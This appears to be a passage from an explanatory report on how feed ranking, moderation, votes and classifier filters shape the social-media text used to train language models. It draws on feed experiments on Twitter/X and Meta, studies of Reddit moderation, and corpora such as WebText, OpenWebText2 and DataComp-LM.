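An experiment inside Twitter found the opposite for abusive posts. Since 2016, the company had kept a random group of users on a chronological feed. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) describes how Bandy and Lazovich used this group to show that users with the ranked feed saw a lower rate of "marginally abusive" posts but more of them in total. Cunningham and colleagues report that users of the chronological feed saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day, and that the rate of abusive ones was about 8 per cent higher. These users therefore saw about a third fewer abusive posts overall (0.62 × 1.08 ≈ 0.67).

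One likely reason for the lower rate is that Twitter's ranker also used quality scores. Another is that a ranker can suppress slurs and threats while promoting political anger that breaks no rule. Twitter also got a new owner and lost many of its staff between the two studies. For a training corpus, the rate matters more than the total, because whoever builds it decides how many posts to take. A sample from Twitter's older ranked feed might have been slightly less abusive than one from its chronological feed.

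### What happened when X users switched feeds

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether a feed changes people's opinions, which an audit at one moment can't show. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could test the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

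Switching on the algorithmic feed moved users' political opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Most of the change came from Republicans and independents, and Democrats' views hardly moved.

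Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. A small sample can't explain this, because more participants started on the algorithmic feed (3,759) than on the chronological one (1,206). Switching the algorithm on or off had no detectable effect on affective polarization or on which party people identified with. Judging by this experiment, X's feed could change people's opinions on issues without making them dislike the other party more.

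Some participants also installed an extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds, giving 268,532 posts from each type of feed.

| Type of post | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% | +2.9 points |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% | +1.0 point |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | +5.9 points |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% | −15.5 points |
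| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | +9.1 points |

The estimates adjust for differences between users and survey rounds, so they don't exactly match the gaps between the two columns. The largest change was in posts from news organisations, which fell by more than half. Liberal posts were still almost twice as common as conservative ones in the algorithmic feed, so a corpus made from either feed would contain more liberal than conservative posts, although the algorithmic one would lean further right. A model's partisan lean would depend on the mix of posts before ranking as well as on the algorithm's shift towards conservative content.

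These results don't show that predicting engagement inherently favours conservatives. The boost for paying subscribers might have contributed, if more of them were conservative, as might other adjustments that outsiders can't see. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argues that the ranker promoted highly engaging political posts, which happened to be more conservative in this setting. If he is right, the same type of ranker could favour the left in another country.

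Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm had a lasting effect because it changed which accounts people followed. Participants who switched it on followed more conservative activists. Later, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points (60 per cent) higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. People who had used the algorithm for years had presumably already followed the accounts it showed them, and kept seeing those accounts after switching it off.

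This also complicates the audits, because a chronological feed reflects the ranker's past influence on whom people follow. Comparing the ranked feed with the chronological one misses that influence because both feeds share it. A corpus of posts only from accounts that people chose to follow would also reflect the ranker's influence.

### Why experiments on readers disagree

In the best-known earlier experiment, academics working with Meta moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months during the 2020 US election (Guess and colleagues, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). Cunningham and colleagues report that the change reduced time spent by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram, but Guess and colleagues detected no effect on polarization or political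 attitudes.

This conflicts less with the X experiment than it first appears to. The Meta experiment switched the algorithm off for users, and doing the same on X had no detectable political effect either. Switching the algorithm on for X users who had been without it did change their opinions, but the Meta experiment didn't test that.

Users who had chosen X's chronological feed were also slightly older, more educated and more interested in news than the others. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted their data to allow for these differences and still found that only switching the algorithmic feed on had an effect. But they accept that the groups may have differed in ways they didn't measure, such as a desire for control. Researchers could settle the question by randomly assigning a feed to people opening their first account, who have no history with an algorithmic feed.

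The Meta experiment also changed several things at once, and some of their effects may have cancelled out. On Facebook, the chronological feed showed people less uncivil content but 70 per cent more content from untrustworthy sources. On Instagram, content from untrustworthy sources rose by 20 per cent. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues wrote that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranker around the election to limit misinformation. If so, the experiment compared a chronological feed with a ranked feed that was set to limit misinformation more than usual.

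Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues avoided this mixture in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025) by changing the ranking of one type of content. Their browser extension found posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party and moved them up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder.

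Hostile posts can change how people feel about the other party, and Twitter's ranker did show people more of them. Yet switching on X's entire algorithm had no detectable effect on those feelings, most likely because it added too few hostile posts. Milli and colleagues found out-group animosity in 8.5 per cent of chronological posts and 11.6 per cent of ranked ones, a difference of about three posts in a hundred, whereas Piccardi and colleagues aimed their whole intervention at such posts. Participants in the Milli study did say that ranked posts made them feel worse about the other side, but they answered right after reading each post, and the feeling may have faded.

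### What readers learn about other people

None of these experiments directly tested whether ranking distorts the norms that readers perceive. An experiment that found no change in affective polarization could still have missed a large change in perceived norms. To detect that change, researchers would have to ask participants to estimate how common an opinion is and compare their answers with a representative survey.

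In their 2024 review, *Inside the funhouse mirror factory*, Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel argue that treating a vocal minority's posts as typical can lead to pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group misjudge what most of the others think. The review combines many types of evidence, but it doesn't measure how much of the distortion ranking causes.

The audits suggest that ranking is only part of the cause. Hostility already appeared in 37 per cent of the political posts in Twitter's chronological feed, and ranking raised that share by 7 percentage points. Comparisons with other types of platform also show that people can become polarized without ranking.

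### What people then write

A corpus built from what people saw counts a widely seen post more heavily than an obscure one. An archive counts them equally:

share of views that are angry = Σ (views × angry) ÷ Σ views

share of the archive that is angry = number of angry posts ÷ number of posts

In the first formula, "angry" is 1 for an angry post and 0 for any other. Suppose an archive has 1,000 posts, 50 of them angry, and the ranker doubles the views of the angry ones. Angry posts now get 9.5 per cent of all views but are still 5 per cent of the archive. The ranker would change the archive only if it led people to write more angry posts or fewer calm ones.

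This could happen through imitation, if people copy the tone of what they read, or through reward, if angry posts reach more people and bring their authors more likes. Changing a participant's own feed can test only imitation, because it doesn't change how many people see that participant's posts. To test reward, a platform would have to vary how widely it shows the posts of randomly chosen authors. Cunningham and colleagues note that platforms' long-running tests of chronological feeds measured effects only on viewers, not on the people who produce posts.

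There is good evidence that people imitate the posts they see. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, which first circulated in 2022, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Participants who saw fewer toxic posts wrote posts that were less toxic. The extension didn't change the ranker, so the experiment is evidence only that seeing toxic posts affects what people write. A ranker that increases the share of toxic posts people see by a few percentage points would presumably have a smaller effect.

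The evidence that rewarding outrage leads to more of it comes mainly from the study of learned outrage by Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues. Based on the relationship they found, if a ranker increased the likes and shares on a user's outraged tweets by half, that user would express 1 to 2 per cent more outrage the next day. This is only a rough guide, because they did not vary the ranker.

Brady and other colleagues later proposed a broader theory, which Milli and colleagues summarise. It holds that people are naturally drawn to information that is prestigious, moral, emotional or about their own group, and that rankers amplify such posts because they get attention. Users who learn from the response would then write more of them. The finding that Twitter's ranker increased anger supports the claim about amplification, but it doesn't show that users changed what they wrote in response.

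Comparing two feeds can't show how ranking has changed what people post over time, however many participants the study has. Both feeds draw on the same platform, where people have been adapting to the ranker for years. If everyone on Twitter had become twice as angry since 2016, the chronological feed would contain angrier posts too, and the difference between the feeds might not change. Milli and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. The long-term effect on content could be close to zero, but they say it may be larger than the effect they measured.

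Researchers could look for the effect in an archive, though an experiment would be better. They could check whether the same users changed their tone after a known change to the ranker, but elections and other news would also affect their tone. They could also compare what the same people wrote in the same week on X and on Mastodon, which orders posts by time. That would hold the author and the news fixed, but many people write differently for different audiences, and those who use both sites are an unusual group.

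## Measure what moderators, rules and votes change

A ranking algorithm changes how many people see a post but leaves the post on the site. When a moderator removes a post, it is missing from every later copy of the site, so moderation can directly change even a complete archive. Moderation can also change what people write, because members learn what moderators allow.

Moderators, rules and votes do not make the remaining text representative of the public. A polite, accurate and well-run community can still give a misleading picture of what most people think.

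### What the written rules cover

Many communities have no written rules. Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance*, read the pages of 1,000 subreddits drawn at random from about 10,000 of the more active ones. Only 523 had rules, 3,789 in total, or about seven each. They then trained a classifier to recognise subreddits with rules and ran it on 100,000 subreddits, about a quarter of which seemed to have rules. Many of the others were inactive or places where a few friends chatted.

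Of the 523 subreddits with rules, 45 per cent had one about the format of posts and 39 per cent had one about staying on topic. Only 24 per cent had a rule against harassment and 20 per cent had one against hate speech, although Reddit's own policy bans harassment everywhere. The rules also varied by subject. Art communities often had rules about copyright, for example, while entertainment communities had rules about spoilers. Only 3 per cent of the rules appeared word for word in more than one subreddit.

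A list of rules doesn't show how strictly anyone enforces them. Their effect on discussion is also hard to determine. *Shaping Online Dialogue* (2023) reports that users interacted more in subreddits that put more emphasis on restricting content. Restrictions might improve discussion, or busy communities might need more of them.

### What moderators remove

Moderators also enforce norms that nobody has written down, and researchers can infer these from removed comments. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) started with about 4.6 million removed comments, which they found by requesting each comment again after 24 hours. After dropping notices posted by bots, replies to removed comments, and small or non-English communities, they had 2,831,664 comments from 100 subreddits.

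"The Internet's Hidden Rules" studied comments that moderators had removed from 100 subreddits. For each subreddit, the researchers trained a classifier on equal numbers of removed and kept comments. They then ran all 100 classifiers on every removed comment to estimate which other subreddits would have removed it. If at least 96 classifiers agreed, they counted the comment as breaking a norm shared by nearly the whole site. They also grouped subreddits whose classifiers made similar decisions, and read samples of comments to work out which norm each type of comment broke. They identified 8 norms that held across most of the site, 21 shared by groups of subreddits and 15 specific to one subreddit.

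| Comments that moderators tended to remove | Where |
|---|---|
| Personal attacks, racist or homophobic slurs, abuse of moderators | Nearly all 100 subreddits |
| Jokes and personal reactions | A group of 22, including r/AskHistorians and r/science |
| Hostility towards Muslims and immigrants | A group of three: r/videos, r/gifs and r/OldSchoolCool |
| Comments that only say thank you | The same group of three, a group of 18 that includes r/worldnews, and two single subreddits |
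| Personal anecdotes and diet advice | r/askscience, among others for anecdotes |
| Arguing with the person who posted | r/creepyPMs, a support community |

Standards therefore differ between human-moderated communities. Training data from r/AskHistorians would contain few jokes, and data from r/creepyPMs would contain few comments challenging a stranger's account of events. Even a site-wide norm can have opposite effects in different subreddits. Moderators of most subreddits removed hostile comments about either Donald Trump's supporters or his opponents, depending on the subreddit. In some gaming communities, players regard toxic behaviour as normal, according to research reviewed in *From toxicity to conformity*.

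The inferred norms are less certain than the counts of removed comments. The classifiers made many mistakes, with an average F1 score (which penalises both missed removals and false alarms) of 71.4 per cent. The researchers couldn't identify a norm for 32 of the 100 types of comment. One of their stranger findings is that a group of 43 subreddits, including r/politics and r/aww, removed comments for excessive hedging. I would want those subreddits' moderators to check a sample before I relied on this finding.

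A community may also disapprove of behaviour that no norm on the list prohibits. Its members may never have tried it, or the moderators may have missed it.

When moderators remove a comment, they often delete the replies too, so a patient correction can disappear along with the insult that prompted it. About 23 per cent of the original 4.6 million removed comments were replies to other removed comments. Many subreddits also use AutoModerator, a bot that checks posts against lists of words, users and websites. In some it removes every match, while in others it only flags posts for a person to review. Chandrasekharan and colleagues couldn't tell its removals from those made by people, and *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) describes such bots as increasingly common.

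Moderators also leave up most comments that break site-wide norms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimated that about 6.25 per cent of comments in 97 popular subreddits broke these norms in 2016, and that moderators removed only about one in twenty of those. At that rate, removal lowers the share of offending comments from 6.25 per cent to just under 6 per cent. Some of these subreddits allow vulgar or sexual comments, so not every case broke a local rule. The direct effect of removal must be much larger in strict communities such as r/AskHistorians, but in a typical popular subreddit the choice of subject and members probably matters more.

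Bans can have a larger effect because they change who writes and where. In 2015, Reddit closed several abusive subreddits, including r/fatpeoplehate and r/CoonTown. Chandrasekharan and other colleagues studied these two in *You Can't Stay Here* (2017). They found that many of the subreddits' users left Reddit, and that those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80 per cent. Reddit itself imposed the bans, so they are evidence about enforcement in general, not about volunteer moderators.

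### Who joins and who writes

People choose which communities to join, so members differ from the public before any moderation or ranking. A forum about panic attacks attracts people who have them, and a subreddit critical of work attracts people who dislike their jobs. The subreddit's posts may describe its members' lives accurately but still be a poor guide to how most people feel about work.

A few members usually write most of a community's text. In *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks* (2014), Van Mierlo found that the most active 1 per cent of members wrote about three-quarters of the posts on support forums for problem drinking, depression, panic and smoking. In *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* (2024), Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues found a similarly lopsided pattern on all eight platforms they examined, including Twitter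 and Usenet, a network of discussion groups that dates from 1979.

An invented example shows how much this can distort a norm. Suppose a forum has 1,000 members, and ten of them write 60 per cent of the comments. Eight of those ten approve of breaking off contact with relatives over politics, compared with 30 per cent of the other members. If everyone's comments reflect their views, then:

share of comments that approve = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60 per cent

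share of members who approve = (8 + 297) ÷ 1,000 = 30.5 per cent

Approval would appear twice as often in training data from this forum as in a survey of its members, even though the forum has no ranking and no biased moderator.

The most active members can also differ from others in tone. In *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes*, Blumer and Kleinberg (2024) analysed nearly 500 million comments posted on Reddit and Wikipedia over 14 years. Toxicity was highest among the most active users on Reddit, but among the least active on Wikipedia. Limiting comments per author would therefore probably make a Reddit corpus less toxic and a corpus of Wikipedia discussions more toxic.

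### Moderators' politics and early votes

Huang, Choi and Wan studied removals in more than a hundred Reddit communities and found that volunteer moderators were more likely to remove comments whose politics opposed their own (University of Michigan, *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*). According to Dataconomy (2024), the researchers examined over 600 million comments and placed people on a scale from 0 (staunch Republican) to 100 (staunch Democrat). Average users scored 58 and moderators 62.

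That four-point gap is small, but an average can hide larger differences within communities. If left-leaning moderators remove conservative comments in one subreddit and right-leaning moderators remove liberal ones in another, both subreddits become more uniform while the site's overall lean barely changes. A corpus drawn from both might look balanced but contain few arguments between the two sides.

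Opponents' comments might also disappear more often because visitors from the other side are ruder. In an experiment described by the magazine Nautilus, researchers wrote vulgar and polite versions of the same political message, which helps to separate the effect of rudeness from that of political bias. Participants whose identity was closely tied to a cause removed almost 30 per cent of the comments that conflicted with their views and about 16 per cent of those that agreed. Other participants removed about 20 per cent of each. Political bias in moderation may therefore depend on who volunteers, and people strongly committed to a cause seem likely to volunteer for a forum about it.

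Moderation isn't inevitably biased, however. Jiang's *Reasoning About Political Bias in Content Moderation* compared comments under left- and right-leaning YouTube videos. Comments on both sides were equally likely to disappear once the analysis accounted for hate speech and extreme content. This doesn't contradict Huang's result, because YouTube's moderation differs from Reddit's, but it shows why a fair test has to compare similarly rude comments.

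Votes also introduce bias because readers can see how others have voted. In an experiment, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor manipulated the scores of 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. A false upvote made the next reader 32 per cent more likely to vote the comment up, and these extra votes accumulated to raise the final score by 25 per cent. A false downvote had no lasting effect because later readers corrected it.

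If a corpus excludes comments below a minimum score, early votes are therefore more likely to get a mediocre comment included than a good one excluded. A score of 100 also doesn't represent 100 independent judgements, so it is weak evidence of how many members approve of what a comment expresses.

### Comparisons across platforms

Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2021), in *The echo chamber effect on social media*, compared political sorting on Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Gab, a lightly moderated platform popular with the right. For most datasets, they estimated each user's politics from the news sites they linked to or liked, and checked whether users interacted mainly with others of similar views. Users split into opposing groups on Facebook and Twitter but formed a single community on each of the other two, which leaned left on Reddit and right on Gab.

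The study doesn't establish that Reddit's design prevents echo chambers, because the researchers may have been looking at the inside of one. They raise this possibility themselves, and their Reddit datasets make it quite likely. They analysed r/politics, r/news and r/The_Donald separately, so the results could not show any division between the members of r/politics and those of r/The_Donald. They also inferred the politics of only 15 to 20 per cent of the Reddit users, compared with at least 90 per cent on Facebook and Twitter.

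Training data from a single like-minded community may be more misleading than data from two hostile ones, because it may make the members' shared opinion look like everyone's, while data from a divided platform at least contains both sides. Whole platforms can be uniform too. Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues (2025), in *Ideological fragmentation of the social media ecosystem*, found less ideological diversity and more unreliable news on "alt-tech" platforms, which present themselves as alternatives to the mainstream ones.

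Avalle and colleagues compared toxicity in about 500 million comments written over 34 years. They used Perspective, a Google classifier that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment rude or disrespectful, and counted a comment as toxic if it scored above 0.6. Using only their figures for news discussions keeps the subject roughly constant.

| Source of news discussion | Years | Main form of moderation | Toxic comments |
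|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram channels | 2018–2022 | User reports, few restrictions | 2% |
| Facebook pages | 2009–2016 | Company staff and software | 6% |
| Twitter | 2020–2022 | Company staff and software | 7% |
| YouTube | 2006–2022 | Company staff and software | 7% |
| Reddit (r/news) | 2018 | Volunteers, with company rules | 9% |
| Usenet | 1992–2005 | Each group's own moderators, if any | 9% |
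| Voat, a former rival of Reddit | 2013–2020 | Few restrictions | 19% |

The platforms known for engagement ranking were not the most toxic. Usenet, which had no engagement ranking, was slightly more toxic than Facebook, and Voat, which resembled Reddit in design, was about twice as toxic as r/news. The subject mattered at least as much as the platform. Only 1 per cent of comments in r/science were toxic, so r/science and r/news differed more than Facebook and Reddit did on news.

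These percentages don't isolate the effect of moderation, because the years, languages and users differ too. The Reddit comments came from Pushshift, which may have copied some before moderators removed them. That would make r/news look worse than it did to its readers. Perspective can also miss inside jokes and indirect insults, and it was trained mostly on recent text, so it may misjudge Usenet posts from the 1990s.

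Longer conversations were more toxic in almost every dataset, but toxic comments did not attract more likes or upvotes. The second finding is compatible with the evidence that likes teach people to express outrage, because outrage and toxicity are different. A post can condemn an injustice angrily without insulting anyone.

### Political sorting in a simulation without ranking

Researchers can't easily remove ranking from a real platform and regrow its network from scratch, but they can simulate doing so. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a small platform with 500 users, each played by a language model. They based the users' ages, politics and other traits on respondents to a US election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone.

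They measured political sorting with the E–I index:

E–I index = (ties across groups − ties within groups) ÷ all ties

The index averaged −0.84 over five runs, so about 92 per cent of the ties were between users on the same political side. The most-followed tenth of users had 75 to 80 per cent of all followers. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship explained about 1 per cent of the variation in follower counts.

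Half of each user's timeline consisted of popular posts from strangers, which is a simple form of engagement ranking, although Larooij and Törnberg present these results as arising without a recommendation algorithm. A second version is a better test because it replaced those popular posts with the newest posts from strangers. Attention became much more equal, and the largest following fell from about 203 users to 56. Political sorting did not decrease, and the link between partisanship and influence grew stronger.

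In this simulation, users' preference for following and reposting people like themselves was enough to produce a divided network, even when the software didn't favour popular posts. A simulation like this can't show how much of the division on a real platform has that cause. It also measured who followed whom, not whether anyone's opinions changed, and it isn't a model of a forum because it had no moderators, downvotes or separate communities.

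The simulated users may also behave unrealistically. Language models learned how partisans behave partly from online text, including text from ranked platforms. If that text exaggerates how much people avoid the other side, the simulated users may avoid it more than real people do. Larooij and Törnberg got similar patterns with two other models, but those models may share the same bias. Hiding users' biographies from potential followers also made little difference, but the posts could still reveal a user's politics.

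Comparing simulations with experiments on people can show which results to trust. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) ran 13,835 simulated users through 20 steps to test ways of getting people to engage with verified news. Adding news to feeds had an effect in the same direction as in a comparable study with human participants, and the effect for a given amount of added news was similar. This supports using simulations to choose which feed changes to try first, but it doesn't validate them for slower processes, such as how a community's norms develop over years.

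### A checklist for one community

Before using a community's text, a researcher can describe its norms by working through these steps:

- Save the written rules from the period when people wrote the posts, since today's rules may differ. Include any rule on AI-written text. *AI Rules?* (2024) tracked such rules by crawling more than 300,000 subreddits in July 2023 and again in November 2024.
- Estimate what share of comments moderators removed, and read a sample of those comments if an early copy exists. Ask the moderators which removals they leave to bots.
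- Check whether moderators remove equally rude comments from different political sides at similar rates.
- Calculate how much of the text the most active 1 per cent and 10 per cent of authors wrote. Estimate how common an opinion is twice, counting each comment once and then each author once.
- Find out what orders the posts, whether readers can see early scores before voting, and how long after posting the collector recorded them.
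- Ask members a few questions from a representative survey and compare their answers with the public's. If that isn't possible, record the difference as unknown.

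## Choose filters for community text

Once researchers know where a community's text came from and what its moderators removed, they have to decide which of the remaining text to train on. Most corpus builders rely on readers' votes, a classifier for good writing, or a classifier for abuse. All three reuse judgements that people made for some other purpose. For example, a Reddit user who upvotes a link is telling other users that it's worth a click, and probably isn't thinking about language models.

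### Votes as a gate

OpenAI trained GPT-2, released in 2019, on web pages that Reddit voters had indirectly chosen. Radford, Wu and colleagues call this corpus WebText in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, OpenAI downloaded the pages linked from all Reddit submissions up to December 2017 with a score of at least 3. It then removed duplicates, Wikipedia articles and non-English pages, which left about 8 million documents.

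A Reddit score is 1 plus the upvotes minus the downvotes, so to reach a score of 3, a page needed two more upvotes than downvotes from people other than the poster. That could be enough to include a long newspaper article by someone who had never used Reddit.

OpenAI published neither the corpus nor the code, so Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen rebuilt it as OpenWebText. Removing near-duplicates and pages under 128 tokens left 8,013,769 documents, or about 40 gigabytes of text, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Open Web Text Corpus* (2019). OpenWebText2, the version in The Pile, covers submissions in all languages from 2005 to April 2020. Pages needed a combined score of at least 3, presumably the total across all submissions linking to the page. The raw version has 69,547,149 documents and the cleaned version has 17,103,059. The builders also removed near-duplicates from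 the cleaned version, so low scores explain only part of the difference.

A vote threshold like this is an easy way to exclude spam and abandoned pages. It also excludes anything that nobody posted to Reddit, and good pages posted to a subreddit too quiet to produce two votes. It counts votes regardless of why people cast them, and many voters may have read only the headline.

The threshold is also the same in every community, so approval from two members of a white nationalist subreddit counts as much as approval from two members of r/science. In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues matched OpenWebText's pages to the subreddits where people had shared them. At least 212,000 documents, about 3 per cent, came from links shared on subreddits that Reddit had since banned or quarantined (hidden behind a warning).

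OpenAI used a blocklist to keep sexually explicit and otherwise offensive subreddits out of WebText, GPT-2's training data. Gehman and colleagues traced some of that data by finding at least 2.3 million WebText documents that were also in OpenWebText. At least 40,000 WebText documents had been shared on r/The_Donald and 4,000 on r/WhiteRights. The researchers rated 4.3 per cent of WebText as toxic, compared with 2.1 per cent of OpenWebText, so the blocklist did not make WebText less toxic than OpenWebText.

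These counts are lower bounds, because the records of who shared what are incomplete. They also include ordinary news stories that were shared in a hateful community, so the 3 per cent figure doesn't measure how much of the corpus is hateful. Reliability was a bigger problem by volume. At least 12 per cent of the shared documents from news sites with a reliability rating came from sites rated low or mixed.

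All three corpora end before 2021, when Reddit moved to ranking by predicted engagement. Their votes reflect what Reddit's older system showed people, and a corpus built the same way today would also reflect the newer ranker. The score threshold matters too. To reach a score of 3, a page needs little more than a few viewers who didn't dislike it, while a threshold of 3,000 would select mainly for pages that were widely distributed.

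To check a vote gate, a corpus builder can count the kept pages by subreddit and by website, then read some from each large group. This requires a record of which submission each page came from. OpenWebText2 has these records, but WebText came without them, so Gehman and colleagues could trace only the part of WebText that overlapped with OpenWebText.

### Classifiers that learn from approved text

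Votes exist only for pages that somebody posted. To filter the rest of the web, developers train a classifier to recognise pages that resemble text they already trust. It works like this:

1. The developers choose positive examples, such as Wikipedia articles or pages that passed a vote gate, and negative examples, usually random web pages.
2. They train a small, fast program to tell the two sets apart by the words and short phrases in them. Many use fastText, a tool that can score billions of pages cheaply.
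3. The classifier gives every page in a web crawl a score from 0 (like the random pages) to 1 (like the trusted text).
4. The developers keep the pages with high scores, using either a fixed cut-off or a lottery that favours them.

GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, used a lottery. As Brown, Mann and colleagues explain in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the positive examples included WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books, and the negative examples were unfiltered pages from Common Crawl. The filter drew a random number for each page and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 minus its score. With the distribution they used, the chance of keeping a page is:

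chance of keeping = (2 − score)^(−α)

With α set to 9, a page with a score of 1 always stays, one with 0.9 has a 42 per cent chance of staying, one with 0.5 has a 2.6 per cent chance, and one with 0 has a 1 in 512 chance. This random selection keeps some text that looks nothing like the trusted examples.

Gao and colleagues used the same method on The Pile's general web pages, with OpenWebText2 as the only positive examples. They chose an α of 3, which kept about 24 per cent of the pages. Even a page with a score of 0 had a 1 in 8 chance of being kept. They also tried the whole Pile as the positive set, but rejected it because the classifier wasn't sensitive enough. So Reddit's voters influenced The Pile twice, by choosing the pages in OpenWebText2 and by providing the standard for judging the other web pages.

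To test whose writing such a filter rates highly, Gururangan and colleagues ran a rebuilt version of GPT-3's filter on articles from high school newspapers across the United States. It was more likely to rate an article as high quality if the school was larger and in a wealthier, better educated and more urban area. The scores also didn't match other ideas of quality, such as factual accuracy or literary prizes. A filter of this kind can therefore narrow the range of people in a corpus without making the text more reliable. A model can't learn the norms of a small rural town if the filter has discarded most of what people there wrote.

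More recent filters use text that a community wrote as well as text it linked to. *DataComp-LM* (2024) is a benchmark in which teams build different training corpora and keep the training method fixed. It compared four sets of positive examples by keeping the top-ranked tenth of web pages under each set and training a 7-billion-parameter model on them. The score below is an average over 22 tasks, rescaled so that guessing gets 0 and perfect answers get 100.

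| Positive examples | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and r/ExplainLikeImFive | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books, as for GPT-3 | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 |

OpenHermes 2.5 is a set of machine-written instructions and answers. The developers combined it with questions and their highest-scoring answers from r/ExplainLikeImFive, where people ask for simple explanations of difficult things. The filter based on this combination won by 3.5 points. The one based on OpenWebText2 came last, although Reddit votes had selected that text too. In a separate comparison at the same size, the original RefinedWeb, a web corpus with no classifier of this kind, scored 36.9, so filtering with OpenWebText2 may have been worse than using no classifier.

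The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the Reddit answers, because the winning set always also included OpenHermes. The tasks also mostly test knowledge and reasoning. Text that resembles a clear explanation should help with these, but the result doesn't show whether the model can accurately predict what people approve of.

Other corpora have adopted the winning classifier. *GneissWeb* (2025), for example, uses it as one of two quality filters. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that the classifier's positive examples are mostly questions, instructions and answers. As a result, it can underrate good text in other formats. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) trained a classifier on the same sources and examined the pages that the classifier gave almost no chance of being high quality.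 Many were well-formed and informative, and some were news articles. That classifier had apparently learned to give lower scores to text that wasn't in a question-and-answer format.

In community text, such a filter would probably keep a helpful explanation and discard a long argument between two neighbours about parking, even if both wrote well. A model might then learn how people explain things but much less about how they disagree. The simplest check is to read the pages with the lowest scores, since you learn more about a filter from a good page scored near zero than from another good page near the top. Another useful check is to compare how much of each community's text the filter keeps.

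Studies disagree about how strict a filter should be. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 40 gigabytes of text each, filtered at different levels of strictness with an OpenWebText2 classifier. Very strict filtering made the models worse on a range of tasks. The DataComp-LM developers found that stricter filtering improved results over the range they tested. Keeping the top 10 per cent of pages gave a score of 41.0, compared with 39.8 for the top 15 per cent and 38.7 for the top 20 per cent. The most likely explanation is that their classifier was better at identifying useful text. If a classifier measures quality only loosely, tightening the cut-off increasingly selects text that fits the classifier's quirks.

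Adding text from trusted communities directly doesn't always help either. When DataComp-LM replaced a third of its filtered web pages with a mixture of Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, academic papers and code, a 1-billion-parameter model's score fell by 1.2 points. The same mixture raised the score by 2.2 points when mixed into C4, a less carefully filtered web corpus. The experiment added all five sources together, so it doesn't show what Stack Exchange contributed.

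### Votes as preference labels

Developers also use votes in post-training, to teach a model which of two answers people prefer. They usually train a reward model, which gives each answer a number, r, and treats the difference between two numbers as a prediction:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If the two numbers are equal, the probability is one half. If A's number is higher by 2, the probability is about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit a large set of recorded choices. Developers can then train an assistant to write answers that the reward model rates highly, so any bias in the recorded choices can affect the assistant's behaviour directly, without a long pretraining run to dilute it.

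Paying people to compare answers is expensive, while forums already have millions of votes. But earlier comments have more time to collect them. Hugging Face's *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)* describes how Ethayarajh and colleagues reduced this problem by including a pair of comments only if the later one had the higher score. Suppose someone answers a question about pastry at nine o'clock and gets 40 points, and a second answer at eleven gets 55. The second answer scored higher despite having less time to be seen, so the dataset includes it as the preferred one. If the nine o'clock answer had scored higher, they would have dropped the pair, because its lead might have come from visibility alone.

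*SHP* contains 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits, which the researchers picked because they were well moderated and valued helpful answers. Both comments in a pair needed a score of at least 2, and the post needed a score of at least 10. *SHP* is still in use, for example in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026).

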